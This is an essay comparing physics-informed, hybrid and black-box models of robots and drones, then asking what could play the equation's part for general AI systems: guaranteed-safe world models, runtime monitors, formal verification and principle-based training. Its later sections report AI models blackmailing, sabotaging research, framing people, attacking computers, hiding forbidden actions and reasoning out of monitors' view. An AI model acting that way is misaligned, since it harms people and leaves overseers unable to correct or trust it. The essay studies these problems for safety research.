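A robot gains energy from its motors and loses energy when its feet hit the ground, so energy conservation is a poor starting assumption. Gruver and colleagues tested the effect of this assumption on several simulated robots from a standard set of control tasks. They recorded each robot while a controller learned its task, fitted networks to 40,000 fragments of three consecutive states, and tested the networks on rollouts of 200 steps.

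Hamiltonian networks had larger errors than plain neural ODEs on every robot. They could in principle have learned the motion, but they had trouble fitting even the training data. The second-order neural ODE did best. Its one assumption, that position changes only through velocity, remains true when motors push and feet strike the ground.

The test runs came from the same recordings as the training data, so they differed from it mainly in length. Gruver and colleagues also evaluated only the forecasts, not how well a planner would have controlled the robots with them.

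### Real walking robots

Even a correct equation for the motion of rigid parts may leave out much of what a real robot does. Schulze, Negri and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Base Deep Lagrangian Networks*, compared three kinds of model on data from a humanoid and two four-legged robots, one of them both with and without an arm. Each model had to calculate the torques and forces that produced a recorded motion.

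The black-box network had no built-in mechanics. The mechanistic model was a full simulator with fitted masses and dimensions. A Lagrangian network fell between the two: it learns the matrix M and derives the other terms on the left side of the equation from it. This version was also constrained by facts such as the robot's constant total mass. The table shows the normalised squared error on test data, using the best version of the mechanistic model for each robot.

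| Robot | Black-box network | Lagrangian network | Mechanistic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyQReal2 (four legs, 125 kg) | 4.5 | 7.8 | 14.5 |
| Spot (four legs) | 4.2 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Spot with an arm | 9.3 | 9.6 | 10.9 |
| Talos (humanoid, 100 kg) | 27.3 | 7.2 | 14.8 |

The black-box network was the most accurate of the three in the first three rows and by far the least accurate on Talos. An older Lagrangian network with fewer built-in facts was even less consistent, with the lowest error of all on Talos (5.2) but an error of 213 on HyQReal2. The extra structure therefore made the results more consistent from robot to robot, but somewhat less accurate on three of the four.

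The mechanistic model performed poorly because it was misspecified. On a simulated four-legged robot that obeyed the rigid-body equation exactly, the best mechanistic model had an error of 0.0006, the Lagrangian network 0.0017, and the black-box network 0.11. The researchers attribute the reversal on real robots to motor and contact effects, which are larger in heavy machines. But the test movements resembled those in training, so the experiments barely tested extrapolation.

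### Unfamiliar loads and wind

A robot arm that picks up an unknown object is a more direct test of changed conditions. In *Context-Aware Deep Lagrangian Networks for Model Predictive Control*, Schulze, Peters and Arenz (2025) started from the known equation of a seven-joint arm without a load. They added a network that computes the missing torques from the last 0.3 seconds of motion, again in Lagrangian form. They trained it only in simulation, with 100 different loads of up to 4 kilograms.

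The real arm then followed a fast path with weights attached. The table shows how much each correction reduced the error in the hand's position, compared with the unloaded equation alone. The Kalman filter, a standard method, here estimates the load as a constant force on the hand.

| Load missing from the equation | Kalman filter | Hybrid model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 kg | 15% | 28% |
| 1.3 kg | 34% | 58% |
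| 2.3 kg | 36% | 62% |

A constant force can represent a load's weight but not its resistance to acceleration, which matters when the arm moves fast. This probably explains much of the hybrid's advantage. The loads were all within the simulated range, so the main new condition was the move from simulation to a real arm. The comparison did not include a black-box model.

With the lightest load, the hybrid predicted the missing torques less accurately on six of the seven joints than the equation for the unloaded arm did, but the arm followed its path better with the hybrid. Good control didn't require accurate forecasts here or with the simulated cart and pole.

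For drones, the comparison with a black-box network comes from simulation. *PI-WAN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a basic equation that includes thrust and gravity but not wind or air resistance. It trained networks on five flight paths in various winds and tested them on two new paths. One network learned from the data alone, and another was also penalized for departing from the equation.

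The black-box network was more accurate on the training paths. On the new paths, its typical errors in acceleration were 0.68 and 0.48 metres per second squared, compared with 0.48 and 0.20 for the penalised network and 2.32 and 0.76 for the basic equation. The penalty helped even though the equation was wrong, probably because the researchers applied it at randomly chosen speeds, orientations and thrusts, which pulled the network towards roughly correct physics where there were no flight data. Regularly choosing new values during training worked better than keeping the same ones.

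On a real drone flying in a circle in front of a fan, the penalised network reduced the average deviation from the intended path from 27 to 19 centimetres. The researchers compared it only with the basic equation in this test, so the flight doesn't show that the penalty beats a black-box network outside simulation.

A hybrid's advantage can also shrink as flights become less like those it was trained on. *Optimizing Control-Friendly Trajectories with Self-Supervised Residual Learning* (2026) compares a basic equation for a real drone with the same equation plus a learned correction. The correction reduced the error in predicted position by 37 per cent on the training flights, 31 per cent on similar flights and 18 per cent on unfamiliar ones.

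### Using the equations to generate training data

Developers of walking robots often use the equations for simulation instead. In a method called domain randomisation, they run thousands of simulated copies of a robot, vary properties such as weight and friction between them, and train one policy that works on all of them. The policy contains no equation and needs no planner. It doesn't have to extrapolate if the real conditions lie within the simulated range and the simulator includes the effects that matter. Retraining the pendulum encoder on simulated recordings worked for the same reason.

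Kotecha and colleagues compared a policy trained in simulation with planners that used learned models. On flat ground in a simulator, the policy and a planner with a black-box model both scored 9.19, and a planner with a Lagrangian network scored 9.38. On stairs with 16-centimetre steps, the policy scored 6.31, the black-box planner 6.91 and the Lagrangian planner 7.31. These gaps are modest, since scores on the stairs typically varied by 0.3 to 0.8. A planner that treated the robot as a single rigid body scored 9.05 on flat ground but failed on steps of 14 centimetres or more, because its equation left out too much.

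Dai and colleagues tested a larger change on a two-legged robot weighing about 19 kilograms. They loaded the robot with another 15 kilograms or put it on a slippery floor, and compared five approaches in a different simulator from the one used for training. Narrow randomisation covered loads of up to 3 kilograms and ordinary floors, while wide randomisation covered both test conditions. The last two approaches in the table also used about 30 minutes of recordings from the new condition.

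| Approach | Success with the load | Success on the slippery floor |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow randomisation | 3% | 54% |
| Wide randomisation | 0% | 0% |
| Wide randomisation, with the conditions inferred from recent motion | 70% | 95% |
| Simulator with refitted mass and friction | 96% | 0% |
| Learned model adapted to the recordings | 97% | 99% |

Wide randomisation produced a gait so cautious that the robot walked on its knees, which counted as a failure. Covering the test conditions in training is therefore not enough if one gait has to suit them all. Letting the policy infer the conditions from the robot's recent motion solved much of this problem.

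The refitted simulator did almost as well as the learned model with the heavy load, a change that its equations describe well. It failed on the slippery floor because the fit gave a friction coefficient of 0.89 instead of the true 0.25. Unlike most mistakes made by a black-box network, this one was foreseeable, because anyone who knew the floor was slippery could have rejected the estimate before the robot moved.

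The winning model is a transformer with no built-in equation of motion. But it first trained on simulations with many different masses and friction values, so it also learned from the equations. When the researchers removed the input that summarises these properties, its success rate fell by 11 percentage points with the load and 14 on the slippery floor.

On the real robot, the policy with narrow randomisation failed all five trials in each condition. The adapted policy succeeded in four of five with the load and all five on an oiled surface. The researchers didn't test the other three approaches on the real robot, so these trials show that adaptation works but not that it outperforms its closest alternatives.

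### Which approach leads?

The leading approach for walking robots is to train policies in randomised simulation, and the best results here come from adding data from the new conditions. Built-in equations play a smaller part. Only 7 per cent of the methods in Piccinini and colleagues' survey are for legged robots, compared with 62 per cent for arms and vehicles, though the survey excludes work that uses physics only in the simulator.

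For robot arms and drones, the evidence favours combining a known equation with a learned correction and fast feedback. This combination beat the equation alone on real machines under new loads and in wind. None of these studies compared black-box, hybrid and mechanistic models as controllers of the same real robot under the same change in conditions. The evidence that built-in dynamics outperform a black-box network in unfamiliar conditions therefore comes mainly from simulations.

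## What could play the part of the equation in a general AI system?

A robot arm obeys the equations of mechanics whether or not its controller contains them. Nobody has a comparable equation for what a language model will write next, or for what an agent (a language model that uses tools to carry out tasks) will do when it reads an email about its own shutdown. The results from pendulums, rivers and robots apply to these systems only if something else can take the equation's place.

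The argument that something can has three premises.

1. Built-in structure improves extrapolation if it stays true outside the training data.
2. A law of this kind governs the behaviour that people want to predict or control.
3. People can write the law down and impose it so that the learned part of the system cannot bypass it.

The physical evidence supports the first premise under certain conditions. For example, SINDy needs the cubic term to model the Duffing oscillator. Language models make the other two premises doubtful, but they give no new reason to doubt the first.

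A language model has an exact law in the sense that its weights define a formula for turning any text into probabilities for the next token, and the developer has every number in it. But this formula came from fitting the data, so its own extrapolation is in question, whereas the pendulum's equation adds information from outside the data. The formula is also too large to reason about. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, points out that even a small model with a few billion parameters is far beyond what verification tools can usefully handle. A developer can check the model's output on individual texts, but not on every text it might receive.

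A learned system can also bypass the equation it is given. In a hybrid model, the network can cancel part of the known equation and still fit the data, as happened with the pendulum's w. An agent can simply not use the equation.

### An equation in a tool

When an agent calls a numerical solver, as in the fluid-flow problem from *TheoPhysEval*, the solver does the extrapolating. For a pendulum, all three premises then hold, because the law is known, it remains true for large swings, and the program that applies it has no learned part.

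The remaining errors come from the choice of equation, which a user can inspect, and from its inputs. If the agent misreads the length of the rod, the solver will accurately compute the motion of a pendulum with the wrong length. The agent might also skip the solver and guess. A developer can prevent that by having ordinary software pass the solver's output directly to the user.

Many systems have no textbook equation. For these, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, suggest having language models write probabilistic programs, which are simulators with random steps. A program for a shop might draw the number of customers in each hour at random and give each customer some chance of buying. People should be able to read such programs, because language models learned to program from human code. Dalrymple and colleagues expect predictive accuracy to be one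 of the main difficulties. A language model can write a simulator of an economy as fluently as one of a pendulum, so it also makes misspecified models easier to produce. Fluent code is no evidence that its rules will hold under new conditions.

A simulator used in this way also constrains only the forecast. A user can have a reliable prediction of the pendulum's swing without knowing whether the agent will delete files while producing the prediction. To constrain the agent itself, a designer has to make its actions depend on the model.

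### Checking actions against a world model

Dalrymple and colleagues call their version of this idea guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks whether the system meets the specification according to the world model.

Suppose an AI system controls a robot arm beside a human worker. The world model could be the arm's equation of motion, with a range of possible loads and frictions. The specification could require that the chance of the robot's hand entering the worker's space stays below one in a million per hour. Before the arm moves, the verifier checks a proof that the planned motion meets this limit. The controller can be a black-box network because the system runs only plans with a valid proof.

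Such a guarantee is only as good as its world model. Dalrymple and colleagues rank types of world model by how much safety each would provide if it worked. Trained black-box simulators rank near the bottom, causal models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics rank higher still.

Hatfield-Dodds objects that this only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches reality. Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, adds that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of rules, and that accurate data on starting conditions would be very hard to obtain. In the terms used for hybrid models, the worry is misspecification, since the arm can still hit the worker despite a flawless proof if the world model is wrong.

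A calculation by Dalrymple and colleagues shows how much depends on this. If the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is really safe with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is the chance of an error at each step, the chance of completing 1,000 steps without one is 99.9 per cent when ε is one in a million, but only 37 per cent when ε is one in a thousand. The proof doesn't supply ε. Finding it requires knowing how often the model goes wrong, which nobody has measured under unfamiliar conditions.

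### Does the world model have to be exact?

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the paper, answers the objection in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). The model has to be sound, meaning that everything it implies is true, but it can leave a great deal open. For example, the pendulum, if released from rest at half a radian, never swings past that angle, because friction can only remove energy. This is true for every value of the friction coefficient a, so the modeller doesn't need to know a.

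The limit no longer holds if someone pushes the pendulum. A modeller can allow for pushes up to a certain strength and get a wider limit, but allowing for pushes of any strength leaves no limit. A commenter on Ammann's essay called it "risible" to claim that sound models can be tight enough to be useful.

The two sides have argued over machines that synthesise DNA. Hatfield-Dodds says that proving a sequence safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Ammann replies that a narrower check could rule out infection by a virus by modelling whether any of the virus's proteins can help it through the outer membrane of a human cell. Such a cautious model could avoid some of the complexity, because it doesn't require simulating a whole body. But Ammann says the check would also reject some helpful gene therapies and is too hard for current technology.

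Ammann's second line of defence is a monitor that compares sensor readings with the model's predictions while the system runs. If they diverge, a simpler backup controller takes over. In one version, the verifier checks only that, two steps from now, the system will still be in a state from which the backup can recover, rather than trying to prove that the main controller will be safe indefinitely. The world model then needs to be accurate only over a short period, and a poor equation causes much less error in a short forecast than in a long one. This suits a robot arm that can stop, but it offers less protection to a robot in mid-stride, and none once an agent has sent an email it should not have sent.

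Ammann recommends the approach for fields that have a solid scientific basis and aren't dominated by chaos, such as the control of electrical grids and supply chains. Ammann concedes that the approach isn't promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a more ambitious reply to the claim that the world is too complex to model. They argue that an AI system can be dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, so if such a system exists, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But accurate prediction, like the transformer's for planetary orbits, doesn't guarantee a model that people can read or a verifier can use. They argue more convincingly that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that an explicit model at least lets people inspect them.

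### From power grids to software

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on these ideas since mid-2024. Its programme originally aimed to demonstrate AI systems operating under mathematical guarantees, and so build consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verified gatekeeper. In the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann judged that a timely international consensus had become less likely. Because general AI models had improved faster than expected, the programme cancelled its machine-learning branch and moved £18 million from it into tools for writing and checking formal models. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

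The first applications are now in cybersecurity, with energy, transport and medical devices to follow as the tools mature. The new priorities postpone the hardest part of the original idea, building a trustworthy model of a complicated physical system, but they don't show that the idea is technically unsound.

Software is the most favourable case, because people designed the rules. A processor's manual specifies what each instruction does, so the world model can be almost exact. In an American defence research programme, formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a manned helicopter. The drawback used to be the labour of writing proofs, which grew steeply with the size of the program. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code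 of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

In such work, the language model can use any rule of thumb to find a proof, because a separate program checks each step and rejects mistakes. This satisfies the premise about bypassing better than most hybrid models do. The guarantee still covers only the properties that someone specified, and it holds only if the processor works as described.

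### Equations for training

Developers do have equations for how a network changes during training. If the computer adjusts the weights W in very small steps, they follow

dW/dt = −(slope of the loss with respect to W).

But solving this equation means carrying out the training, so it gives no forecast in advance. For that, developers use scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to small models and extrapolated to large ones. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), fitted

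loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. They fitted the formula to more than 400 models, the largest with about 16 billion parameters. For DeepMind's existing model Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the formula gives 1.99. For a model a quarter of that size with 1.4 trillion tokens, which takes about as much computation, it gives 1.94. They trained the smaller model, and it outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tests.

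Based on an earlier scaling law, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) recommended that a developer with ten times as much computing power make the model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended about 3.2 times as much of each. The earlier curves had looked smooth over many orders of magnitude, so developers could not tell from the good fit that the advice was wrong for larger models.

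The constant 1.69 in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula is the loss that an infinitely large model with infinite data would still have. Like the ecologist's ceiling, it lies far beyond the data. When Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) refitted the formula to data recovered from the original charts, they got 1.82. The losses that the two versions predict for the 70-billion-parameter model differ by only about 2 per cent. Besiroglu and colleagues also found the original confidence intervals implausibly narrow.

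Forecasts of the loss have worked very well over shorter distances. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an accurate prediction of GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation.

Abilities are harder to predict because they can depend on the loss in complicated ways. If a task requires ten correct steps in a row, raising a model's accuracy on each step from 80 to 90 to 99 per cent raises its success rate on the whole task from 11 to 35 to 90 per cent. OpenAI did predict GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. On another task, earlier models had become worse as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed existing data on many tasks and found that performance scaled predictably in only 39 per cent of cases.

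Scaling laws predict how well a larger model will do on average on familiar kinds of text or tasks. The extrapolation that matters most for safety is to unfamiliar situations, where scaling laws don't predict what any model will do. Nothing in the network has to obey them, either.

### Principles instead of cases

A principle such as "do not deceive the people you work for" resembles a law more closely, because it is meant to apply in every situation. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared training on examples of good behaviour with training on the reasons for it. The tests placed Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The table shows how often it did so, averaged over the three tests.

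| Additional training | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Refusing to misbehave in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more reasoning about ethics | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million | 1% |
| Advising users on their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the last row, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, so the training is quite different from the tests. This training still matched the best direct training with a twenty-eighth of the data, and it did best on a broader audit of misbehaviour. By contrast, Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas similar to the tests. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training. As with the networks trained on data from only one basin, good results on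 familiar cases were little guide to results on unfamiliar ones.

The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of principles. In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 19 per cent, so giving advice did little by itself. The rewriting may have worked because it added principles, or because it improved the answers in other ways.

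Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing the principles alone. Before the usual training on examples, they trained models on documents that discuss a written specification of the intended behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could then adopt different values, depending on the specification. This is the best reason to compare a principle with an equation, because both can influence which rule a model extends to new cases when many rules fit the same data.

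But a principle such as honesty doesn't constrain a network the way an equation does. The solver in a hybrid model applies the known equation at every step, whatever the network has learned. The network has to interpret a written principle itself, and after training its weights can still produce any behaviour. Even a PINN's penalty is more definite, because anyone with the equation can calculate how far a forecast violates it, and there is no such calculation for honesty.

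Several of Kutasov and colleagues' results show how loose the connection is. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one of the dilemmas when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, whereas a pendulum follows the same equation whatever it is called. Models trained on the constitution gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what they themselves think. Misbehaviour also fell further when the training prompts told the model to stop at nothing while the sample answers showed good behaviour, so the stated principle was the opposite of the intended one.

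Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully understand why their methods work and can't rule out harmful behaviour that their tests miss. Lindsey, who studies the internal workings of Anthropic's models, was less optimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update also mentions attacks by Claude and other AI systems on real computers, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic had applied the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. Teaching a model principles may therefore generalize better than teaching it cases, but not well enough for anyone to predict what the model will do.

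### How far the argument reaches

The case for transfer is strongest where nobody needs a law of the AI system's own behaviour. If everything the system does must pass a check based on a true law, the network can remain a black box. The 123 software libraries are the clearest evidence, and solvers called by agents work similarly when software enforces their use. As language models improve, they can write more of the models and proofs, so such checks could spread to fields where they used to be too expensive. Ammann expects many narrow applications to add up to fairly wide coverage.

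This still requires some trust in the AI system. A proof checker can catch a false proof, but people have to notice if the AI system writes a world model that leaves something out or a specification that permits too much. Ammann's plan for ARIA therefore lists the reliability of alignment training as an open question for the programme itself.

The first argument against transfer is that such checks can't cover behaviour whose effects depend on how people think and react, such as giving harmful advice or manipulating someone in conversation. Nobody has a law of human behaviour that stays true under new conditions. Unlike a pendulum's friction, people also change in response to the system. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of drivers who become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them, which would invalidate safety estimates from earlier test drives.

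Dalrymple and colleagues propose to model each person as a set of possible behaviours and to prove that an action is safe whichever one occurs. This could work when a simple limit is enough, such as the top speed at which a pedestrian can step into the road. For a conversation, a set that included every possible reaction would probably leave almost no sentence that could be proved safe.

Restricting AI to tasks with good models would avoid the problem, but it would also rule out other useful work. Hatfield-Dodds expects machine learning to continue to outperform explicit software at the things it does best, so people will keep using it without guarantees. One commenter asked Ammann what fraction of economically valuable work would remain if AI systems did only what people can formally verify. For work that can't be formally verified, developers have to rely on training and monitoring. Monitoring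 may be getting harder, since Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.
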